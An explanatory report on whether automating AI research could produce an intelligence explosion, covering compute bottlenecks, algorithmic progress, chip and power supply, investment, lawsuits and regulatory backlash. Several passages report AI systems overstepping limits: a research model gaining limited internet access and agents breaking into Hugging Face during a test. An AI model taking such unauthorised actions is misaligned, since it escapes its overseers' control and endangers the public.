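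The data are too weak to show which estimate is better. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three.

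The first estimate is fragile too. It drops to 0.89, below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Even a σ of exactly one, which imposes no ceiling, could prevent a software intelligence explosion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing takes about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending. With a fixed stock of chips, a 1 per cent increase in AI labour would raise research effort by only a third of a per cent. This divides the returns to research by three, so a return of 1.4 becomes 0.47. After this correction, all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for AI fall below 1.

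### Progress that depends on scale

A shortage of large experiments matters less if small ones produce the same results. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that they often do not. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the algorithms responsible.

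Researchers took a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. They then measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the modern components had improved efficiency less than twofold. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement.

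The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. At a modest level of performance, the Transformer needed about an eighth as much computing, and at a more demanding level about a twenty-ninth. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, its advantage is about 350-fold. The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a better division of the training budget between model size and data, which contributed a factor of 3.7. In all, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain, or nearly 12 doublings, more than ten of which come from these two changes. With a very small training budget, the total gain would be only about 20-fold.

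Gains that depend on scale could fade if the stock of chips stayed fixed, and they also make algorithmic progress hard to measure. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger models that all use the same algorithms. The models' efficiency appears to rise by 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, but does not rise at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

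Small experiments might also miss the next Transformer, because its advantage could be slight, or even negative, at that size. Josephson similarly reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the advances most helpful at scale take the most computing to find and validate.

These results come from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. They also leave out later work on reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which others estimate to be equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. An algorithm that helps at large scale may still take little compute to discover. Google's researchers trained the original Transformer in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips. Even if their stock of chips stayed fixed, companies could use such a new design in training runs as large as today's.

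### Cheaper and better-chosen experiments

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with eight modern chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also identifies advances that improve models even with little computing. But this count gives every innovation equal weight, and Gundlach and colleagues find that a few provide most of the gains. Barnett also finds that the computing used to develop the more demanding innovations has doubled every year.

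A stronger reply builds on Eth and Davidson's point that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Neither input becomes scarce relative to the other, so λ only has to exceed β, even if σ is low. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate instead assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same, because better algorithms also make the largest models more capable and researchers then need more capable test models.

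Davidson (2025) replies in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that, if this argument were right, progress in algorithms would already have slowed. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet progress has not slowed. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this reply, because part of that progress may have come from the larger training runs themselves.

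Researchers may not need near-frontier experiments if they can extrapolate from smaller ones. If they could predict the result of a full-size run from one a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many useful tests. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolation from very small scales is already possible. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a one-off improvement does not change the long-run condition for an explosion. To change it, extrapolation would have to keep improving as AI does. A thousandfold increase in useful tests could still support a great deal of progress before the scarce input held it back.

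AI might also choose experiments better. Chan and colleagues report that, in some situations, AI systems already predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. But the gain from selection alone is limited. If one experiment in ten succeeds today, perfect selection would give at most ten times as many successes from the same number of experiments. To gain more, AI would also have to propose better ideas.

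### How high is the ceiling?

How much a bottleneck matters depends on where it limits AI progress, and economic estimates of that limit range from twice today's pace to about 100 times. Epoch AI cited an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson calculates that, if labour and computing start with equal shares, this elasticity limits AI progress to about six times its current pace, however many AI researchers a company has.

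Davidson considers a limit below 10 implausible and thinks the true limit is probably above 30. Most of the economic estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, and they don't cover workers who become cleverer or think faster. AI researchers also have options that a washing-machine factory lacks, such as shrinking an experiment or stopping it early. These are good reasons to distrust the low estimates, but they don't show that the limit is high.

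The limit also depends heavily on labour's initial share. Ho and Whitfill's spending figures suggest that this share is a third, while Davidson assumes it is half.

| σ | Maximum pace if labour's share is a half | Maximum pace if it is a third |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 | 5.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |

A commenter on Davidson's post objected to the whole calculation, arguing that by the same reasoning, a company whose only computer was a man with an abacus would have concluded that modern chips could make its progress only about four times as fast. The formula uses the present balance of labour and computing as its baseline, so it can give absurd results if either is already very scarce.

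Even with a limit on the pace of progress, AI could advance a long way before it slowed down. Suppose efficiency has been doubling every year, β is 0.4, and unlimited AI labour arrives while the number of chips stays fixed. If the limit is 32 times the current pace, efficiency rises about 300-fold in the first year. That is about eight years of progress at the old pace, which would meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion. Discoveries then get harder, and progress falls back to its old pace after three and a half years. If the limit is 2.8 times the current pace, efficiency rises about fourfold in the first year, or two years of progress at the old pace.

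Allowing for compute bottlenecks, Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a very large software explosion, meaning a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

### An experiment that could decide

Ho and Whitfill propose randomised trials of research inputs, as well as tests of whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Combining the two would address the dispute most directly. A leading AI company could give similar teams equal experimental compute, vary only their AI labour, and then test each team's best discoveries in a full-size training run.

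The differences in labour would have to be very large. The table shows how much research effort would rise if labour's initial share were a third.

| Increase in AI labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 10 times | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 1.5 | 4.6 | 20 |

Doubling the labour would hardly distinguish the three cases, because ordinary differences between teams would hide the effect. A hundredfold increase would distinguish them clearly. A company couldn't hire enough people for that, but it could run enough AI agents, as long as it counted the chips used to run the agents separately from the chips used for experiments.

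The full-size test is essential because a team with plentiful labour might find many improvements that work only in small models. It is also the main obstacle, because few companies can afford an experimental training run of that size. If a hundred times as much AI labour produced only 50% more progress, a software intelligence explosion would be very unlikely, and further acceleration would depend on getting more chips.

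## How fast can chips, power and physical experiments expand?

The supply of AI chips is growing quickly, though more slowly than in the year after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, doubling in under five months. There are signs of a further slowdown, but the apparent change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in its sales figures.

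About half of this growth comes from better chips and half from more of them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that a single chip's performance has improved roughly 1.6-fold a year since 2015, so the number of chips must also rise about 1.6-fold a year to reach 2.5-fold growth overall. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, largely because newer chips are better suited to running agents. An AI research workforce can therefore grow faster than the chip supply even without better algorithms.

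Doubling times for chip supply have become longer, but they should be getting shorter if AI were already speeding up supply. This is only weak evidence about a future in which AI designs the chips and runs the factories, because people still do most of that work.

### Power for the chips

One AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 is next, with 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. About one in five of Epoch AI's estimates is likely to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

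The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, about 2.2 times the power of New Carlisle today. Chips become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, so the site could hold roughly 3.6 times as much computing power as New Carlisle does now. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that pace it would grow almost sixfold by the same quarter. The trend will therefore slow unless companies finish a larger site by then that they have not yet started.

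Worldwide, if computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and chips' energy efficiency 1.4-fold, demand for electricity grows about 1.8-fold. By late 2025, AI data centres had the capacity to draw tens of gigawatts. If their demand grew at that rate from 30 gigawatts, it would pass 500 gigawatts in five years, more than the United States' current average electricity use. Computing power can keep growing at its present rate into the 2030s only if chips improve in efficiency much faster, or countries build power stations much faster, than they do now.

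### Shortages that move along the chain

In 2026, though, chips have been harder to get than power. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how the main constraint has moved. In 2023 it was advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. Manufacturers expanded packaging, and in 2024 and 2025 the most common constraint was power. By early 2026 it was the production of the chips themselves. An H100, a chip Nvidia launched several years ago, cost more to rent in 2026 than when it was newer. This fits Chollet's picture of one bottleneck replacing another, but the computing power of new chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year throughout.

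AI companies achieved part of that growth by outbidding other buyers, which they can do quickly but not indefinitely. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production, which makes the processors. In principle, AI companies could increase their share of logic production about eightfold, or three doublings. They have much less room to increase their share of memory. High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, and needs three or four times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. CNAS reports that AI already accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, so taking the rest would less than double AI companies' supply.

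Buyers of phones and computers bear much of the cost. In a December forecast described by Gangwar (2026) in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, the market researcher IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by 14 per cent in 2026 and another 12.6 per cent in 2027, to their lowest level since 2012. It expects the average price to rise 16.5 per cent in 2027, to $682. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) adds that IDC expects only a slight recovery in 2028. The head of SK Hynix, one of the three main memory makers, says the memory shortage could last until 2030.

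### Why factories and grid connections take years

Once companies can no longer take supplies from other industries, they need new factories. A chip factory goes through these steps:

1. **A manufacturer commits the money.** Memory makers have often built too much during booms, and a market with more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s now has three. According to CNAS, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the success of ChatGPT.
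2. **Builders put up clean rooms.** A single speck of dust can ruin a chip, so these rooms have to be cleaner than an operating theatre. A new factory takes two to four years, and sometimes longer.
3. **Engineers install the machines.** The hardest to get are extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. One weighs 165 tons, and ASML cannot make more until its own suppliers expand.
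4. **Engineers tune the process.** A new production line turns out many faulty chips at first. Because a silicon wafer spends around three months going through an advanced line, engineers may wait that long to see the full effect of a change.

Manufacturers can get a little more output from existing factories. TSMC has run its most heavily used lines above their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance, which it can't do indefinitely. It had also sold all the capacity of a planned Arizona factory before breaking ground.

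Before connecting a data centre, the grid operator studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load. It then orders transformers and other equipment, which often take years to arrive, and builds the upgrades. A new long-distance line may need the consent of many landowners and local authorities. New power stations also have to queue for a connection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in *Queued Up* (2024) that a typical US plant completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a connection to starting operation.

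Some companies avoid the grid. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that developers of the largest proposed AI campuses plan to build and run their own power supply. In 2024 xAI, now part of SpaceX, got its first Colossus data centre running in about four months by using an existing factory building and bringing in gas turbines. But this approach depends on turbine manufacturers, which have other orders to fill.

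More intelligence could shorten several of these steps, because grid studies, permit applications, factory design and finding the cause of a fault are mostly analysis. Better forecasting could have saved even more time, since a manufacturer that predicted 2026 demand in 2023 might have had a new factory open by now. Intelligence would do less to speed up wafer production or transformer winding, unless it led to a different process. It could also help companies get more from existing factories by designing chips that provide more computing power per wafer.

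### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed thinking about such limits in terms of the marginal return to intelligence, meaning how much faster a task goes if the people or machines doing it are cleverer. He adapted the idea from the economic concept of the marginal return to labour, the extra output from one more worker. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, greater intelligence may add little when a task is limited by slow experiments, missing data, human rules or the laws of physics.

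Moderna's Covid vaccine shows that thinking can take up only a small part of a project's time. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and US regulators authorised the vaccine 342 days later.

| Stage | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 2 | Analysis |
| Making and testing the first batch | 63 | Manufacturing, safety checks and approval of the trial |
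| Early human trials | 133 | Giving doses and watching for reactions |
| Main trial, to its first result | 112 | Waiting for volunteers to catch the virus |
| Final data and authorisation | 32 | Further follow-up and review |

An infinitely clever designer would have saved two days, or 0.6 per cent of the total. This comparison slightly understates the design work, because researchers had already spent years studying related viruses and the method of delivery. But the main trial still required waiting. About 30,000 volunteers received two injections 28 days apart, and researchers counted infections only from two weeks after the second injection, six weeks after the first. They then had to wait for enough people to fall ill. Their first analysis used 95 cases, 90 of them among volunteers who had received a placebo.

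More volunteers would have shortened the wait for infections, but not those six weeks. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra researchers speed up work only as far as people can divide it, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Moderna's project beat it mainly because governments paid for production before the results were in, which allowed stages to overlap.

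Amodei thinks that intelligence will be badly constrained at first but will gradually find ways round the constraints, and he predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. One way would be to choose drugs better. Around nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so better selection could avoid many trials without shortening any of them. Another would be to use existing knowledge to replace a slow measurement with a quick one. Regulators later accepted updated Covid vaccines on the strength of antibody measurements, without waiting for trials to count infections. They could do so only because earlier, slower trials had shown how antibody levels related to protection, so physical experiments still set the initial pace.

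### Loops that strengthen one another

Software research and chip research help each other, which matters because software alone may run out of easy discoveries and chip technology alone may improve too slowly to make up for it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one field makes research in other fields more productive. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software. Higher output also pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if all these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of discovery, even if no single loop does so alone.

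An invented example with two loops shows why. Suppose that each doubling of research effort can sustain 0.6 doublings of software efficiency. Suppose the same holds for computing power per dollar. Both returns are below 1, so neither field could keep accelerating alone. But on a fixed budget, the amount of AI research a company can afford is

software efficiency × computing power per dollar

One doubling of effort therefore leads to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 further doublings of effort, so progress accelerates. The table uses Jones's formula with λ = 0.6 and β = 1 in both fields, and sets the first doubling of software efficiency at one year.

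| Time taken by | Only software improves | Software and chips both improve |
|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 15.8 months | 10.4 months |
| 3rd doubling | 20.9 months | 9.1 months |
| 5th doubling | 36.4 months | 6.9 months |
| All five | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Revenue can make up the difference when technological feedback falls short. If each doubling of effort across the two fields returned only 0.9 of a doubling through technology, but also brought in enough revenue to pay for another 0.2, the total would be 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues add up feedback loops in the same way.

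Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, in which full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation of other fields produce infinite growth within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The systems-thinking critics could accept the mathematics but doubt that automation will advance that fast, because the remaining tasks may be the physical ones that are hardest to automate.

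A further difficulty is that the table assumes better chips help with software research as soon as engineers invent them. In practice, computing power per dollar has doubled only about every 2.5 years, and designs that need new factories have to wait for them. During that wait, software would follow the slower column. Six years is long enough to build between one and three factories in succession. Ord's theorem about generation times implies that chip production would have to become enormously faster for the loop through factories to contribute to literally infinite growth. The loop could still speed up growth.

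Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself. It gives software about 50 per cent, chip technology 65 per cent and chip production, the slowest loop, 80 per cent. Chip production may get the highest estimate because a second factory is about as hard to build as the first, whereas a second discovery is usually harder. The estimates are judgements based on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of the economists behind the 2026 model, so they don't independently support that model.

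### Could robots build the factories?

Factories can multiply without more workers only if machines do the physical labour. The economists Davidson, Halperin and colleagues argue in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that abundant machine intelligence could greatly increase the production of goods as well as the pace of research. The most direct way to expand production would be for robots to build more robots and the factories that make them.

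How fast such a system could grow depends on how long it takes to produce new equipment worth as much as itself. Suppose an industrial complex of robots, machine tools and buildings produces a third of its own value each year, after repairs, and reinvests all of it in expansion. It would double in about 2.4 years, or in one year if running day and night tripled its output. If technology doesn't change, this growth is exponential, and its rate rises only if the machines also get better or cheaper.

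In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect three stages. AI would first direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and with today's physical technology the whole system could copy itself about once a year. Much later, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. This last estimate is far more speculative than the one-year figure because it relies on analogies with living things that reproduce that quickly and on how costs have fallen as production has grown.

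Today's robots are a long way from this. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9 per cent more than the year before. At that rate, the number doubles every eight years. Most are arms that repeat a narrow range of movements. If general-purpose robots started from the same number and doubled every year, they would take nine or ten years to match the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers in number.

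An economy of robots would also need copper, ore and land, and new mines often take more than a decade to open. However, to get more chips, AI companies would need to automate only the supply chain for chips and electricity, which employs far fewer people than the whole economy but includes some of the most exacting physical work there is. A robot that can pour a factory's foundations would do little to speed up chip production if ASML's suppliers still polished the mirrors for its lithography machines at the old pace.

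## Do markets and institutions slow AI progress or speed it up?

Someone has to pay for chips, power stations and robot factories, and AI companies need customers and permission to build. Investors, buyers, residents, courts and governments are therefore part of the system in which an intelligence explosion would take place. Their reactions can slow AI progress, as when residents block a data centre, or speed it up, as when investors respond to a better model by funding more chips.

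### Four steps from the laboratory to daily life

The best-known argument for slow change comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy, as electricity did, but over decades, and they reject the idea of a fast take-off. In slides for the World Bank, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the steps with programming:

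1. **Invention:** Researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
2. **Innovation:** Developers turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. **Adoption:** People and firms start to use the product. Some individuals, for example, make simple apps with it.
4. **Diffusion:** Organisations, laws and habits change to take full advantage of it. Software might eventually suit each user individually.

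Different things limit the speed of each step. A product may work in tests and fail in use. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a close reading of the essay, this happened with the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Adoption takes time because users have to learn what a product is good for and who is liable when it fails. Diffusion can be slower still, because many organisations may have to change together. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the disadvantages of keeping it are obvious.

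Counting users can make these steps look faster than they are. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but only for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 per cent, which implies that people got about a quarter more done in the hours they used it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day.

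Use has grown a great deal since then. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. But in a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

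### What held up the electric factory

Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite precedent is the electrification of factories. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet History News Network notes that an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and did not supply half until the 1920s.

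In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. The belts ran at a single speed, and the builders stacked the floors around the engine. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor, which changed little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines to suit the work. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) finds that electricity saved energy, but that the extra output from the same labour and capital mattered more.

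The economic historian Paul David, whom *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes, blamed the delay largely on the old factories, which still worked and so were unprofitable to replace. A better motor would not have made an old building wear out sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the limits on AI's effects similarly lie outside the AI system, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

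The comparison probably exaggerates the delay for AI. Companies can run an AI service on computers they already own, and a sufficiently flexible AI might fit into an existing job without anyone reorganising the work. Later technologies have also raised productivity sooner. IMF (2025) describes the productivity gains from computing as unprecedentedly fast and large compared with the early gains from steam. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual early effects would not make AI continuous with past technologies. That is correct, since accelerating growth also looks gradual at first.

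A more basic difference is that a dynamo cannot design a better dynamo. Electrification shows how long an economy can take to reorganise around an invention, but it gives very little evidence about how fast an invention could improve if it did its own research.

### AI companies as their own first customers

Narayanan and Kapoor make a much stronger case for limits on AI's effects, which delay changes in hospitals, factories and offices, than for limits on its capability, which delay the next AI system. In the 2025 guide, they say they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

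Narayanan and Kapoor offer two arguments for limits on capability. The first is that developers often have to see how people use a system before they can improve it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to collect data on real roads with each version, whereas AlphaZero could practise chess against itself. Some of the knowledge AI would need is also secret or exists only in employees' heads, and societies restrict experiments on people. The second argument is that people already perform some important tasks about as well as possible. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI to forecast elections much better than trained teams of people do, because chance affects the results so much.

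Neither argument applies very well to AI research. Designing an algorithm is not much like forecasting an election, and a company with a better coding model can give it to its own engineers the same day, without finding a customer or waiting for a regulator. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing code themselves to copying snippets from chatbots, and then to using agents that write and edit entire files. In *Where I stand on RSI*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) observes that the few organisations using thousands of agents at once to improve their own work are the leading AI companies, particularly OpenAI and Anthropic. AI research could therefore accelerate long before most of the economy does.

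Narayanan has conceded part of this. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, he said the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He also said the pressure to adapt had reached software engineers and AI researchers first. He still does not expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. He could be right even if research inside the companies became ten times as fast.

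AI companies face some of the usual delays. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or slow adoption might keep people doing much of the research even after AI could do all of it. Managers still have to learn which results they can trust. But these companies understand the product better than any other customer, and they have more to gain from using it quickly.

Slow adoption elsewhere would not protect the public from what such companies could do. Suppose most businesses use AI five years behind the best. If AI research became ten times as fast and the delay stayed the same, the gap would equal 50 years of progress at the old pace.

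### How money feeds the loop

Customers can also accelerate AI progress, even if AI does none of the research. Better models bring in more revenue, the company spends it on computing power, and more computing power produces better models. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, if we leave out data, the strength of this loop is

(effect of capability on revenue) × (effect of training compute on capability)

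where each effect is an elasticity. The loop can sustain acceleration by itself if the result is above 1. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 per cent more training compute makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and that each 1 per cent gain in capability raises revenue by 2.5 per cent. The strength is 1.25, and each doubling of compute takes 16 per cent less time than the last. If wary customers hold the rise in revenue to 1.5 per cent, the strength falls to 0.75 and each doubling takes 19 per cent longer.

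Limits on AI's effects can also limit its capability. If hospitals and banks take years to adopt a model, its developer has less money for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even minor obstacles to selling AI will slow progress if it continues to depend on more computing power.

For now, investors shorten this delay by paying in advance. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but their spending depends mostly on outside investment. Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November 2026 raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is four-fifths of the combined annual revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached in July. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs very roughly $50 billion, including its chips, so the money could pay for about one and a half sites the size of Anthropic's current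 largest site.

Investors pay for what they expect AI to do, and Salvaggio calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. But their expectations can fall faster than revenue. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that AI companies will have to justify their spending largely through use across the economy, which will require dealing with court cases, regulation and old computer systems. If widespread use takes longer than investors will wait, the feedback loop between investment and AI progress could weaken suddenly.

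AI progress may also become too expensive. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find AI progress has sped up but each further step has cost more. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI companies could "run out of GDP". If spending of $500 billion a year tripled annually, it would reach about $120 trillion after five years, roughly what the world now produces in a year. Investment can keep growing at such rates for long only if AI makes the economy grow much faster.

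### Why it is hard to slow down alone

Rivalry between companies strengthens the loop further. A company that pauses bears the loss alone, while everyone benefits if the pause prevents an accident. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest competitor and the competitor keeps working, an 11-day pause uses up about an eighth of the lead, and a six-month pause leaves the company three months behind.

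Companies could avoid this problem by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law makes that risky. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

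Governments have a similar problem with one another. *AI is not normal technology* argues that the United States and its allies must keep control of AI's direction and not slow their defences while adversaries speed up their means of attack. A government that accepts this will hesitate to impose a pause that binds only its own companies.

### The backlash of 2026

Rapid progress has also provoked opposition, which is damping feedback. Local residents have had the strongest effect on construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. That total is only slightly more than the value of Anthropic's share sale. Developers can often build elsewhere, so a cancelled project may only delay computing power, although a new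 site needs new permits and grid connections.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an accident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. Even if both pauses had stopped all its work, OpenAI would have lost 25 days, or 7 per cent of the year. The lasting changes may matter more. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI's account of the measures, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a model needs one review before staff can use it and another before release. These reviews add to the generation time of every later model that goes through them.

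Lawsuits had not visibly changed the pace of AI progress by early December. California sued OpenAI in November because the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. According to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and other non-profits had sued five AI developers to block further work on the most advanced models. If a court granted that request, it would slow AI progress far more than any reaction so far.

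*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the non-profits cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Talk of an intelligence explosion therefore feeds a reinforcing loop by attracting investors and a balancing loop by giving opponents evidence to use in court. Lambert thinks San Francisco's competitive AI culture amplifies such fears, and recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted.

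Proposed bans go further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill, which has not become law, to outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show listed warning signs, and to pause advanced development. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Narayanan, who does not expect an intelligence explosion soon, also considers fully automated self-improvement a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. To enforce such a rule, regulators would still need access to companies' internal research, which takes place long before they release a product.

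Opposition to AI could grow quickly if it leaves workers worse off. The IMF notes that real wages stagnated in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution even as output per worker rose. Narayanan warned in his keynote that the political backlash will get worse if AI researchers simply accept that AI will do much of their work. However, a backlash against lost jobs would come only after AI had spread through the economy, perhaps too late to affect an acceleration inside a few companies.

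### Is an explosion the right thing to worry about?

Almost every discussion of AI safety that Smith hears is about whether recursive self-improvement is near, and whether companies should "pace the frontier", or deliberately slow down, to prevent an intelligence explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have.

The attack on Hugging Face supports his doubt. It happened in July 2026, when, by Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, the feedback loop was still too weak to sustain acceleration. AI can evidently cause serious harm without an intelligence explosion, so a safety policy that waited for signs of one would have missed this attack. Such a policy would also miss a company that gained dangerous abilities by buying more chips.

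Speed still matters because technical and social safeguards take time to build. Cunningham and colleagues expect a rapid acceleration to leave less time to build them, and to turn one company's or country's small lead over others into a large advantage in power.

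## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up its own development at Anthropic. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, released on 5 November 2026. It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that help from AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. But Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version, and the doubled pace could be the start of an intelligence explosion or a gain that soon fades.

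### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

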